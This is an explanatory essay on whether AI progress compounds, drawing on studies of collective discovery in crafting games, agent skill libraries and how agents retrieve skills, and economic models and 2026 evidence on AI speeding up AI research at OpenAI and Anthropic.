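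Nisioti and colleagues explain this with the example of wool, which requires both scissors and a sheep. If everyone follows the first promising path, which leads to scissors, nobody finds the sheep. Separate pairs can explore both paths and then combine what they find. But the advantage appeared only when the software automatically passed each player's discoveries to its neighbours. When the models had to copy discoveries themselves, they did so slowly, and the two kinds of group performed about the same.

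Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found a similar result in a 2016 laboratory experiment with people, in which partially connected groups accumulated more innovations than fully connected ones. But a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, which used a simpler search problem, found that more connections helped. Separate paths may matter less when players don't need to combine two lines of discovery.

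What players share seems to matter more than how much they share. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, simulated groups of ten players who favour empowering items. With standard ways of sharing, groups found 66 to 70 different items in 150 turns. Colas and colleagues then had a language model write and improve programs that decide who receives which information, and with the best programs, groups found 85 to 97. The amount of information a program sent did not correlate with its success. Good programs passed on recent and rare discoveries, and some told players which of the pairs they could try had already failed.

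The best program led standard sharing by 37 percent after 150 turns and 36 percent after 300. In the equation dN/dt = cN^φ, a higher c gives a lead that stays at about the same percentage, while a higher φ gives one that keeps widening. The steady lead therefore suggests that better sharing made every trial more productive but didn't make discoveries compound more strongly.

Groups also use many more trials. Ten players taking 150 turns each make 1,500 attempts, so even 97 items is only about 0.06 discoveries per trial, a fifth of the rate for individual people. Part of the gap comes from the rule that players must make an item themselves before they can keep it. Better sharing helped larger groups more, raising the total by 17 percent with six players and 49 percent with twenty. It also raised the total by 16 percent in groups of Gemini 3.0 Flash agents.

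Some newer models share their results effectively without being told to. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to predict. Each copy had eight test points per function, and some groups also had a message board. Only three of the 13 models clearly benefited from the board, but Google's Argon 4 improved from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Five copies that pool their results have up to 40 test points per function instead of 8, so the gain comes from sharing work rather than accumulating skills.

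### What a closed game leaves out

In a game with a fixed table of recipes, a strong enough player can learn every recipe, and then there is nothing left to discover, however capable the player is. In GemForge, a crafting game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 worked out every rule on the benchmark's checklist in at least one trial, while most other models found useful chains of recipes but missed some of the alternatives. A slowdown near the end of such a game is therefore not evidence that real technologies will run out.

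Little Alchemy 2 also leaves out the most plausible way for φ to rise above 0. Its items are only ingredients, so making the "hacker" item, for example, doesn't help the player search the recipe table. If AI agents often build tools that make later trials take less effort, φ could be higher for them than for any player of the game.

Other features make the game easier than real discovery. A single trial shows whether a pair works, whereas a real agent's script may work on one website and fail on another. Every trial also takes the same time, while outside the game a complicated combination usually takes longer to test than a simple one. Finally, the game's designer chose recipes that make sense to people, so common sense helps more than it would with an unsolved research problem. These features probably make φ higher in the game than in practice, at least for skilled players.

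The open-ended experiment in *TerraLingua* (2026) has no fixed list of recipes. Agents based on language models live in a simulated world where they can create new artefacts and extend one another's work. Some populations built long chains of artefacts, while others collapsed or failed to keep developing. Agents built on earlier work when survival pressure, limits on what they could process and shared artefacts reinforced one another, and scale, intelligence and creativity weren't enough on their own. Without a recipe table, researchers have to judge what counts as a new item, which makes φ harder to measure.

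## AI agents that store and reuse skills

Unlike an item in Little Alchemy 2, a program that an AI agent has stored can do part of the work of making the next program. If agents reuse skills this way, a new skill should take less effort as the library grows, which would put the compounding exponent φ above 0. This requires agents to write skills that work, find them when they are relevant, and build new skills out of them.

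### How a skill library works

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, was one of the first with a skill library. *SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this library as a growing set of JavaScript functions that Voyager has verified and can look up by similarity of meaning. The paper notes that Minecraft suits this approach because an action there always has the same effect, so a program that works once should keep working.

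SkillDroid operates Android phones. The first time someone asks it to set an alarm, a language model works through the Clock app one tap at a time. The system checks that the alarm is set, replaces the specific time with a blank, and stores the sequence of taps as a skill. When the user later says "Wake me up at 6 tomorrow", the system matches the request to the stored skill, fills in the blank and replays the taps, usually without calling the model. If an unexpected screen appears, the system calls the model. If a skill fails too often, the system marks it for rewriting.

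Other agents store skills as written instructions instead of code, often as a folder with a text file and some scripts. The model still has to read the instructions and reason through the task, so these skills save less computing power than code but work better when tasks vary.

### Writing skills that help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written skills help agents complete tasks. Seven models tried 84 automatically graded tasks from 11 fields, first without skills and then with curated skills, which people had selected and reviewed. The curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. Five of the models also tried the tasks after writing their own skills, and the results were very different.

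| Model | Pass rate without skills | With skills it wrote itself | With curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| Average of the five | 22.3% | 21.0% | 38.8% |

With curated skills, the small Haiku model did better than the much larger Opus 4.5 did without them. The improvement in pass rate ranged across fields from less than 5 points in software engineering to 52 in healthcare, and curated skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks.

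The average gain is probably higher than a typical user would see. Before accepting a task, reviewers ran it with and without skills to confirm that it was a meaningful test of them, which may have removed tasks where skills made no difference. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, the survey by Yubo Li, describes a stricter test, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which 49 publicly available software skills raised pass rates by only 1.2 percent on average, and 39 of them brought no improvement.

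The self-written skills failed partly because they were vague. A model might write "use pandas for data processing" without saying which functions to use. In specialised fields such as manufacturing, models often didn't realise that they needed special knowledge. But each model had to write its instructions before trying the task, so it could only write down what it already knew. The result is therefore little evidence about agents that learn from experience.

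*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from skills that agents draw from their own attempts. The system edits only the skill library and leaves the language model unchanged. The agent retrieves a few skills, attempts a batch of training tasks and gets a score for each task. A model then reads the records of these attempts, one category of task at a time, and proposes new skills, edits and deletions. The system tries the edited library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the changes only if the average score rises. Across four benchmarks, SELM beat other methods of developing skills in most settings.

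SELM's skills can include things the model learned only by trying, such as which approach failed. SELM also throws away changes that don't help, whereas nobody checked the self-written skills in SkillsBench before the models used them. Checking seems to matter a lot. Yubo Li's survey reports that removing the step that checks new skills from the CoEvoSkills system lowered its pass rate on SkillsBench from 71.1 to 41.1 percent. Another system, SkillWeaver, did worse on its hardest web tasks with unpractised, unverified skills than with no skill library.

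But experience doesn't help every model. In SkillFlow-Bench, which the survey also covers, agents start with no skills and write them while working through families of related tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 raised its completion rate from 62.7 to 71.1 percent. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.6 points despite a skill-use rate of 67 percent, and GPT 5.3 Codex lost 6 points.

Checking also takes effort, which a larger library doesn't reduce. If SELM's separate set contained 100 tasks, checking each batch of changes would take 100 extra runs, whether the library held ten skills or a thousand. An agent that spent most of its effort on checking would face the same limit as Weitzman's researchers, who can't add ideas faster than they can test them.

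SELM's scores for individual skills also don't account for task difficulty. Each skill's usefulness score moves towards the average result on the tasks for which the agent retrieved it, and SELM retires skills whose scores fall too low. A skill that raises success on very hard tasks from 5 to 25 percent could therefore score lower than a useless skill that the agent retrieves for easy tasks. SELM limits the number of active skills as well, so once the library is full, the agent has to drop an old skill for each new one.

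### Why agents rarely reuse what they store

A skill that works once may never be useful again. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in two systems that solve mathematics problems and whose developers had reported higher accuracy. One, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that a computer can check and stores lemmas, which are smaller results that might help with later proofs. It stored more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the records of its successful attempts, only 1,233 were given to the model that wrote the final proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. When the researchers counted every lemma whose name appeared in two solutions, even if its text had changed, they found six.

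The other system, TroVE, answers word problems by writing Python functions. It ended up with 15 stored functions and successfully reused a function three times in 3,201 questions. It twice reused a function that checks whether a number is prime, and once reused a function that checks for perfect squares.

Lemmas could still help as examples, even if the model never copies them. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave LEGO-Prover a separate, empty library for each problem, so nothing could carry over. It solved only one fewer problem out of 12. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but allowed it the same number of attempts, its accuracy rose on three of the four subjects tested. They suggest the original gains came from retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote over many answers.

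In a follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and found that each attempt used about 6 times as much computing power as an attempt by a simpler system without a library, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. The next table compares the share of problems each system solved.

| Model | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing cost |
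|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (all problems) | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o (a fifth of the problems) | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini (a tenth of the problems) | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, the library of lemmas seems to help at an equal number of attempts, but the gain comes from the extra computing power that runs with the library use. None of the three models shows a clear advantage for the library when computing power is equal. The o3-mini result rests on about 24 problems, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

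Language models may still be able to reuse what they store, despite these results. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover copied a stored lemma word for word into 13 of its 189 successful proofs, so it can use a lemma when one fits, but its lemmas were too specific to fit a second problem. For TroVE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions were too varied and that Python's standard libraries already covered whatever the questions had in common.

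When tasks repeat, agents often reuse stored skills. In Chen and colleagues' test of SkillDroid, the agent replayed a stored skill in 79 of 150 rounds, which covered only 15 types of task. But for capabilities to compound through recombination, an agent has to use old skills in tasks that differ from the ones it wrote them for, not just replay an alarm skill to set another alarm. LEGO-Prover and TroVE almost never used skills this way.

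### Finding the right skill in a larger library

An agent also has to pick the right skill out of everything it has stored. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested how well models do this as the library grows. The libraries held between 5 and 200 made-up skills, each with a name and a short description, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had to name the one that matched a task. Accuracy was above 90 percent with up to 20 skills but fell to about 20 percent with 200. The results fit this curve:

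accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, and α is the accuracy in a small library, about 0.97. κ is the library size at which accuracy has fallen by half, which was 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. γ sets how steeply accuracy falls, and the fits gave 1.72 and 1.56, respectively.

The table below applies the curve for GPT-4o-mini. The third column is the product of the first two, the number of skills the agent would choose when it should. The last column is the chance that the agent would choose correctly three times in a row if its errors were independent. It would have to do this to build a new skill from three old ones.

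| Skills in the library | Chance of choosing the right one | Skills it would choose correctly | Chance of three right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 74% |
| 50 | 72% | 36 | 37% |
| 100 | 45% | 45 | 9% |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 0.8% |

The number of skills the agent can find (third column) peaks at about 45, when the library holds about 110. Each skill added after that reduces the number it can find. According to this curve, an agent that searched one long list would lose the ability to combine skills long before it lost the ability to use them one at a time.

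But similarity between skills caused more of the trouble than the size of the library. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When ten of the 20 were lookalikes, such as a skill for averaging numbers alongside one for adding them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percent. The length of each skill's instructions made no clear difference.

Sorting the skills into groups recovered much of the loss. The model first chose a group, then a skill within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to about 84 percent, and GPT-4o's from about 63 percent to about 72 percent. Some of the errors would have been harmless in practice, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct.

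The same test is a reason not to treat 84 or 92 as a fixed capacity. The fitted curve predicts that GPT-4o would be right about 35 percent of the time with 120 skills in an unsorted list, but it was right about 63 percent of the time with this different set of skills and tasks. Yubo Li's survey reports an even milder decline, listing the same study's accuracies as 92 percent at 64 skills, 78 percent at 128 and 64 percent at 256. Those figures don't match the paper's January 2026 text, which tests no library larger than 200 and reports about 20 percent accuracy at that size. They might come from a different version.

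*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models with real skills from public collections. The agents saw only each skill's name and a short description, and had to decide whether to open the full instructions. The researchers placed the right skill in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, with the rest chosen at random. Performance fell mostly between 1 and 10 skills and changed little after that. When agents failed, they had usually opened no skill. They chose a wrong one in only a few percent of runs, mostly when its description was broad, such as "software-architecture".

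This seems to conflict with the steady decline that Xiaoxiao Li found, but differences between the tests could explain it. Li told the models to name a skill, so they couldn't fail by ignoring the library, whereas Han and colleagues let them choose whether to use one. Skills picked at random from nine fields are also mostly different from one another, and Li found that models make few errors when the skills differ. Han and colleagues stopped at 30 skills, so their results can't show whether newer models would also lose accuracy at 100 or 200.

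Whether an agent opens the right skill also depends on the harness, the software that manages the model's tools and input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 32 percent of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code but in 65 percent in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 did so in about 97 percent of runs in both. When Han and colleagues gave the models the full skill instructions from the start, models that had often ignored skills used them much more.

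An agent that opens a skill may not follow it fully. Even the models that followed instructions best completed only about 64 percent of the required steps, weighted by importance. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that had a skill library with runs of the same model on the same task without one. When the agent followed the skill poorly, it completed less of the task than it did with no skill, apparently because it committed to a method and didn't carry it through. A more capable model could get more out of the same library, but the gain would come from the model, not from the number of skills.

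Agents can use much larger libraries if the skills are well organised. Yubo Li's survey describes Graph of Skills, which records the dependencies between skills and retrieves dependent skills together. With libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, it maintained task scores while giving the model less text to read. SkillRouter searches a pool of 80,000 skills by comparing their full text, because names and short descriptions leave out too much.

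Grouping can work at that scale too. If each menu has ten options and the agent chooses correctly 95 percent of the time, it needs two choices to find a skill among 100 and gets the right one 90 percent of the time. Among 10,000 skills, it needs four choices and is right 81 percent of the time. That drop is much smaller than the collapse on a flat list, but the larger library still requires more choices and leads to more errors. Good retrieval keeps a large library from slowing the agent down, but any speed-up has to come from what the agent does with the skills it retrieves.

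### Keeping the library in working order

Libraries also fill up with duplicates, outdated skills and skills that no longer fit together. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls this "skill technical debt", after the software engineering term for shortcuts that cause trouble later. An agent can work around a broken skill during one task, but the skill will cause the same failure next time unless the agent also fixes the library.

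The system records what each skill needs, what it produces, how to check the result, how it tends to fail, and which other skills it depends on. It uses simple rules and the logs of past tasks to merge duplicates, repair or remove skills that keep failing, and add missing checks. This takes almost no calls to a language model.

With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps succeeded on 79.5 percent of household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, 8.8 points more than the best alternative. According to Yubo Li's survey, its success rate falls to 71.9 percent without library maintenance, about a point above the best alternative, so maintenance accounts for most of its lead. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to other agents that retrieve skills, those agents gained only 0.7 to 2.9 points. The test counted workable plans as failures if they didn't exactly match a reference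 plan.

The survey gives a more striking example from AutoRefine, another skill-learning system. When its developers switched off pruning and merging, the library grew to 4.5 times the size, but the agent's success rate on travel-planning tasks fell from 35.6 to 31.1 percent. Utilisation of the library fell from 0.71 to 0.08. If that figure is the share of stored skills that the agent used, the agent was using about half as many skills as before. The number of stored skills would therefore have been a misleading measure of how fast the agent was learning.

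Some developers avoid part of the retrieval problem by training the model on its stored skills, so that it no longer has to look them up. According to the survey, this can build in mistakes as well as good procedures, and skills inside a model are harder to inspect and edit. Training also takes computing power, which should count toward the resources needed to gain the skill.

### Cheaper repeats or faster learning

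SkillDroid is the clearest example of a skill library saving work. Over 150 rounds, it succeeded 85.3 percent of the time, 23 points more than an agent without memory, and made 49 percent fewer calls to the language model. Its success rate rose from 87 to 91 percent between phases of the test, while the other agent's fell from 80 to 44 percent as the wording of the requests became more varied. All 79 replays of stored skills succeeded, and they ran 2.4 times as fast as working the task out.

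Nearly all of the saving in model calls seems to come from tasks that SkillDroid already knew. It replayed a skill in 53 percent of the rounds. If replays needed no model calls and every other round needed as many as it did for the agent without memory, SkillDroid would have saved about 53 percent of the calls, close to the 49 percent that Chen and colleagues measured. These figures therefore give no sign that its library reduced the calls needed for unfamiliar tasks. The overall success rate implies that SkillDroid succeeded in about 49 of the 71 rounds without a replay, or 69 percent, so most of its reliability also came from repetition.

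Stored skills can still speed up learning indirectly. If they reduce the model calls needed for repeated tasks, an agent with a fixed number of calls can use the rest to learn new skills. Suppose an agent can make 1,000 calls a month, its routine work takes 600 of them, and each new skill takes 10. It learns 40 skills a month at first. If stored skills halve the calls needed for routine work, it learns 70 a month, and if they eliminate those calls, it learns 100. The agent learns faster as its library grows, so φ is above 0 for a while. But it can't learn more than 100 skills a month as long as each one takes 10 calls, so φ then falls to 0.

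An agent would keep learning faster only if its old skills kept reducing the work needed to learn new ones. This is plausible in some cases. An agent that can already log in to a website, download a table and draw a chart might only have to work out how to join these steps to produce a monthly report. A skill that tests other skills automatically could reduce the work needed to learn all later ones. However, the agent would have to find such skills reliably in a growing library, and checking and maintaining the library would have to take less work than the skills save.

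Published results rarely include the numbers needed to tell whether stored skills help an agent learn new ones faster. Yubo Li writes that researchers under-report how many skills an agent adds, revises, merges or removes per task or per dollar. Most papers give a success rate at the end of training, which depends on both how useful the skills are and how fast the agent learned them. SkillFlow-Bench tracks cost and the number of skills, but its 166 tasks are split into 20 families, and the agent starts each family with an empty library. Each family has only about eight tasks, which is too few for a large library to develop.

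A direct test would give an agent new tasks of equal difficulty at several library sizes and measure the total resources it uses to acquire each working skill, including failed attempts, checks and maintenance. A copy of the agent with an empty library would have to attempt the same tasks, because some might be easy for the model even without stored skills. Suppose the agent needs 20 calls to acquire a new skill when it has 50 skills. When it has 100, φ is 0 if it still needs 20 calls, about 0.5 if it needs 14, and 1 if it needs 10.

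## AI systems that do AI research

A more efficient AI system can add to the effort that goes into the next improvement, whereas a better variety of corn doesn't increase the number of corn researchers. If developers halve the computing power needed to run an AI system that does research, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it.

This changes the idea production function. Suppose research effort S grows in step with the technology A, so that doubling one doubles the other. The effort term S^λ then becomes A^λ, and progress follows

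dA/dt ∝ A^λ · A^φ = A^(λ+φ)

With effort fixed, the exponent was φ alone. Because φ is 1 − β, the new exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where the returns parameter r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even without more chips or people.

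The next table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, λ is 0.6, the number of chips is constant, and the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Time for 5 doublings | 3.9 years | 6.7 years |
| Time for 10 doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Time for 10 doublings if effort stays fixed | 47 years | 344 years |

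The equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years when r is 1.5. When r is 0.75, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but the feedback still cuts the time for ten doublings from 344 years to 20, so AI can greatly speed up AI research without setting off an explosion.

According to the philosopher Toby Ord, growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, a condition that is not explicit in the equation. Each round involves finding an improvement, building it into a model and putting that model to work. If every round takes at least a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

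Research effort may also grow more slowly than efficiency, A. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises research effort by only s percent, the exponent is λs + φ, and growth accelerates only if r times s is above 1. If r is 1.5, s must be above two-thirds. Determining whether growth will accelerate therefore requires estimates of both the returns to research (r) and how much research effort a better AI system adds (s).

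### Estimates of r for software

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on research effort and results are very imperfect.

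Erdil and colleagues illustrate some of the difficulties with Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. They measure its efficiency by how much less computing it needs to play at a given level. Effort is harder to define, because it could include only the people working on leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group often grows much faster, which makes r look lower. Leaving out the chips that researchers use for experiments makes r look higher, because some of the progress then seems to have required no input. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and a smooth curve fitted to the earlier years would have missed that jump.

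As with chips, steady growth allows a rough estimate: r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples every year, since both the staff of leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have roughly tripled annually. They also collect several estimates of algorithmic progress, which imply very different values of r:

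| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages, but even the two that cover all stages differ by almost a factor of two in r. Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row, so r is 1 in their calibration.

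They then ask how much a better model has to raise research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If r is 1, an increase in research productivity of at least 15 percent per point is enough.

Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point, a little over half the required strength. They think the engineers probably overestimated the effect.

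This conclusion is uncertain in both directions. If r is 2.1, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the same survey answer exceeds it. The average also doesn't show when the gains came. If all of the fourfold rise came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent per point. But making an engineer four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast, because research also needs experiments. METR's researchers conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

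### Whether experiments hold up the loop

Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other development work. If AI multiplies the number of ideas but not the number of chips, a backlog of ideas may build up, as it does in Weitzman's model of recombination.

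How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace computing power. Researchers might learn as much from fewer runs by designing better experiments, or they might need a certain number of runs whatever they do. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. In the table below, labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and only labour increases.

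| Increase in research labour | Research effort if each needs the other (elasticity 0.5) | Intermediate case (elasticity 1) | If one can replace the other (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

In the first case, research effort can at most double, however much labour is added. A feedback loop that works only by adding labour therefore soon stops increasing research effort, and the exponent falls back to φ. In the intermediate case, effort grows as the square root of labour, so growth accelerates only if r is above 2. Yet with ten times the labour, the highest result across the cases is only about 2.4 times the lowest, a difference that noisy historical data could easily hide.

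Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A better test would be to randomly give some research teams more people and others more computing power. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

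People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient. If training a test model takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This works if small tests predict how large models will behave, but less well if researchers have to test each idea at full scale and that scale keeps growing.

Some algorithms may also be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where A represents the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until T grows. Real algorithms needn't be so restrictive, though a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that past progress has favoured large models.

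AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 units, and AI halves the cost of the second every year. The total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and then to about 56. Efficiency improves by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 11 percent in the third. It can never reach double its starting level, because the first process still costs 50 units. Someone who saw only the first year's gain could mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

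### OpenAI's loss record

Until recently, outsiders had little direct evidence of how fast the leading companies were improving their training methods. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure is loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

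*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, loss should fall more slowly over time if computing power and efficiency grow steadily.

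The loss of OpenAI's models fell in 2026, as it would if gains were compounding, but a single jump would look much the same. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that time OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, was an exception, and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss. So part of the fall in 2026 only brought the loss back to a level OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model.

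Including the earliest models also makes the slow period look steadier than it was. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI released those models within about a year of each other. Averaged over the three and a half years to early 2026, that one fall of 0.08 is 0.023 a year, almost exactly the slow rate. The record therefore looks more like a quick fall, a long plateau and another quick fall than a slow trend that suddenly sped up.

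gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the second fall that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power that it hadn't been able to use before, loss would have dropped sharply even with no help from AI. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat.

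If a backlog explains the faster fall in loss, the fall should soon slow again as the backlog runs out. If AI research is compounding, the fall should continue and possibly steepen. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Pachocki expects more progress and forecasts that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A sudden fall in loss could therefore mean only that OpenAI had moved its effort back to pretraining.

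The loss data break from the earlier trend, but two broader capability indices do not. In a December 2026 research note, METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, the loss figures and the capability scores could both be right, but a sevenfold acceleration in loss would not mean a sevenfold acceleration in capability.

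### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at capability more directly. Staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

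METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. They have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they used to provide two-thirds of the growth, and three times as fast if they provided half.

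Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, as in the intermediate case above, labour has to rise by the square of that range, a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates that perhaps ten times as much labour is needed by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

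This calculation helps separate a speed-up from compounding. If Anthropic's pace doubled and then held steady, AI would have given it one large speed-up. But fishing-out means that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold that pace, so a lasting doubling would be evidence of continuing feedback. For the pace to accelerate, the help would have to grow faster still. One year at the higher pace isn't enough to tell whether the pace is holding steady or accelerating.

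nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects a single jump. The pace of the whole field also roughly doubled in 2024, but nearly all of that came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the field as a whole isn't moving at four times its original pace. Perhaps Anthropic simply got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

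Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this argument. The earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and one of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. That measure allows models only five attempts at writing working code and gives them no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't see, and AI assistance could have provided a further boost after an early one from reinforcement learning.

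### How much of the research AI does

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing by the company. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a separate September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

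These figures measure the work that goes into research, not the progress that results. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If writing code had taken a third of everyone's time and Claude wrote 90 percent of the code instantly, research would still go only about 1.4 times as fast. AI also helps people with the work they lead, so the real gain could be much larger. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used an earlier report of an eightfold rise in code to argue that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

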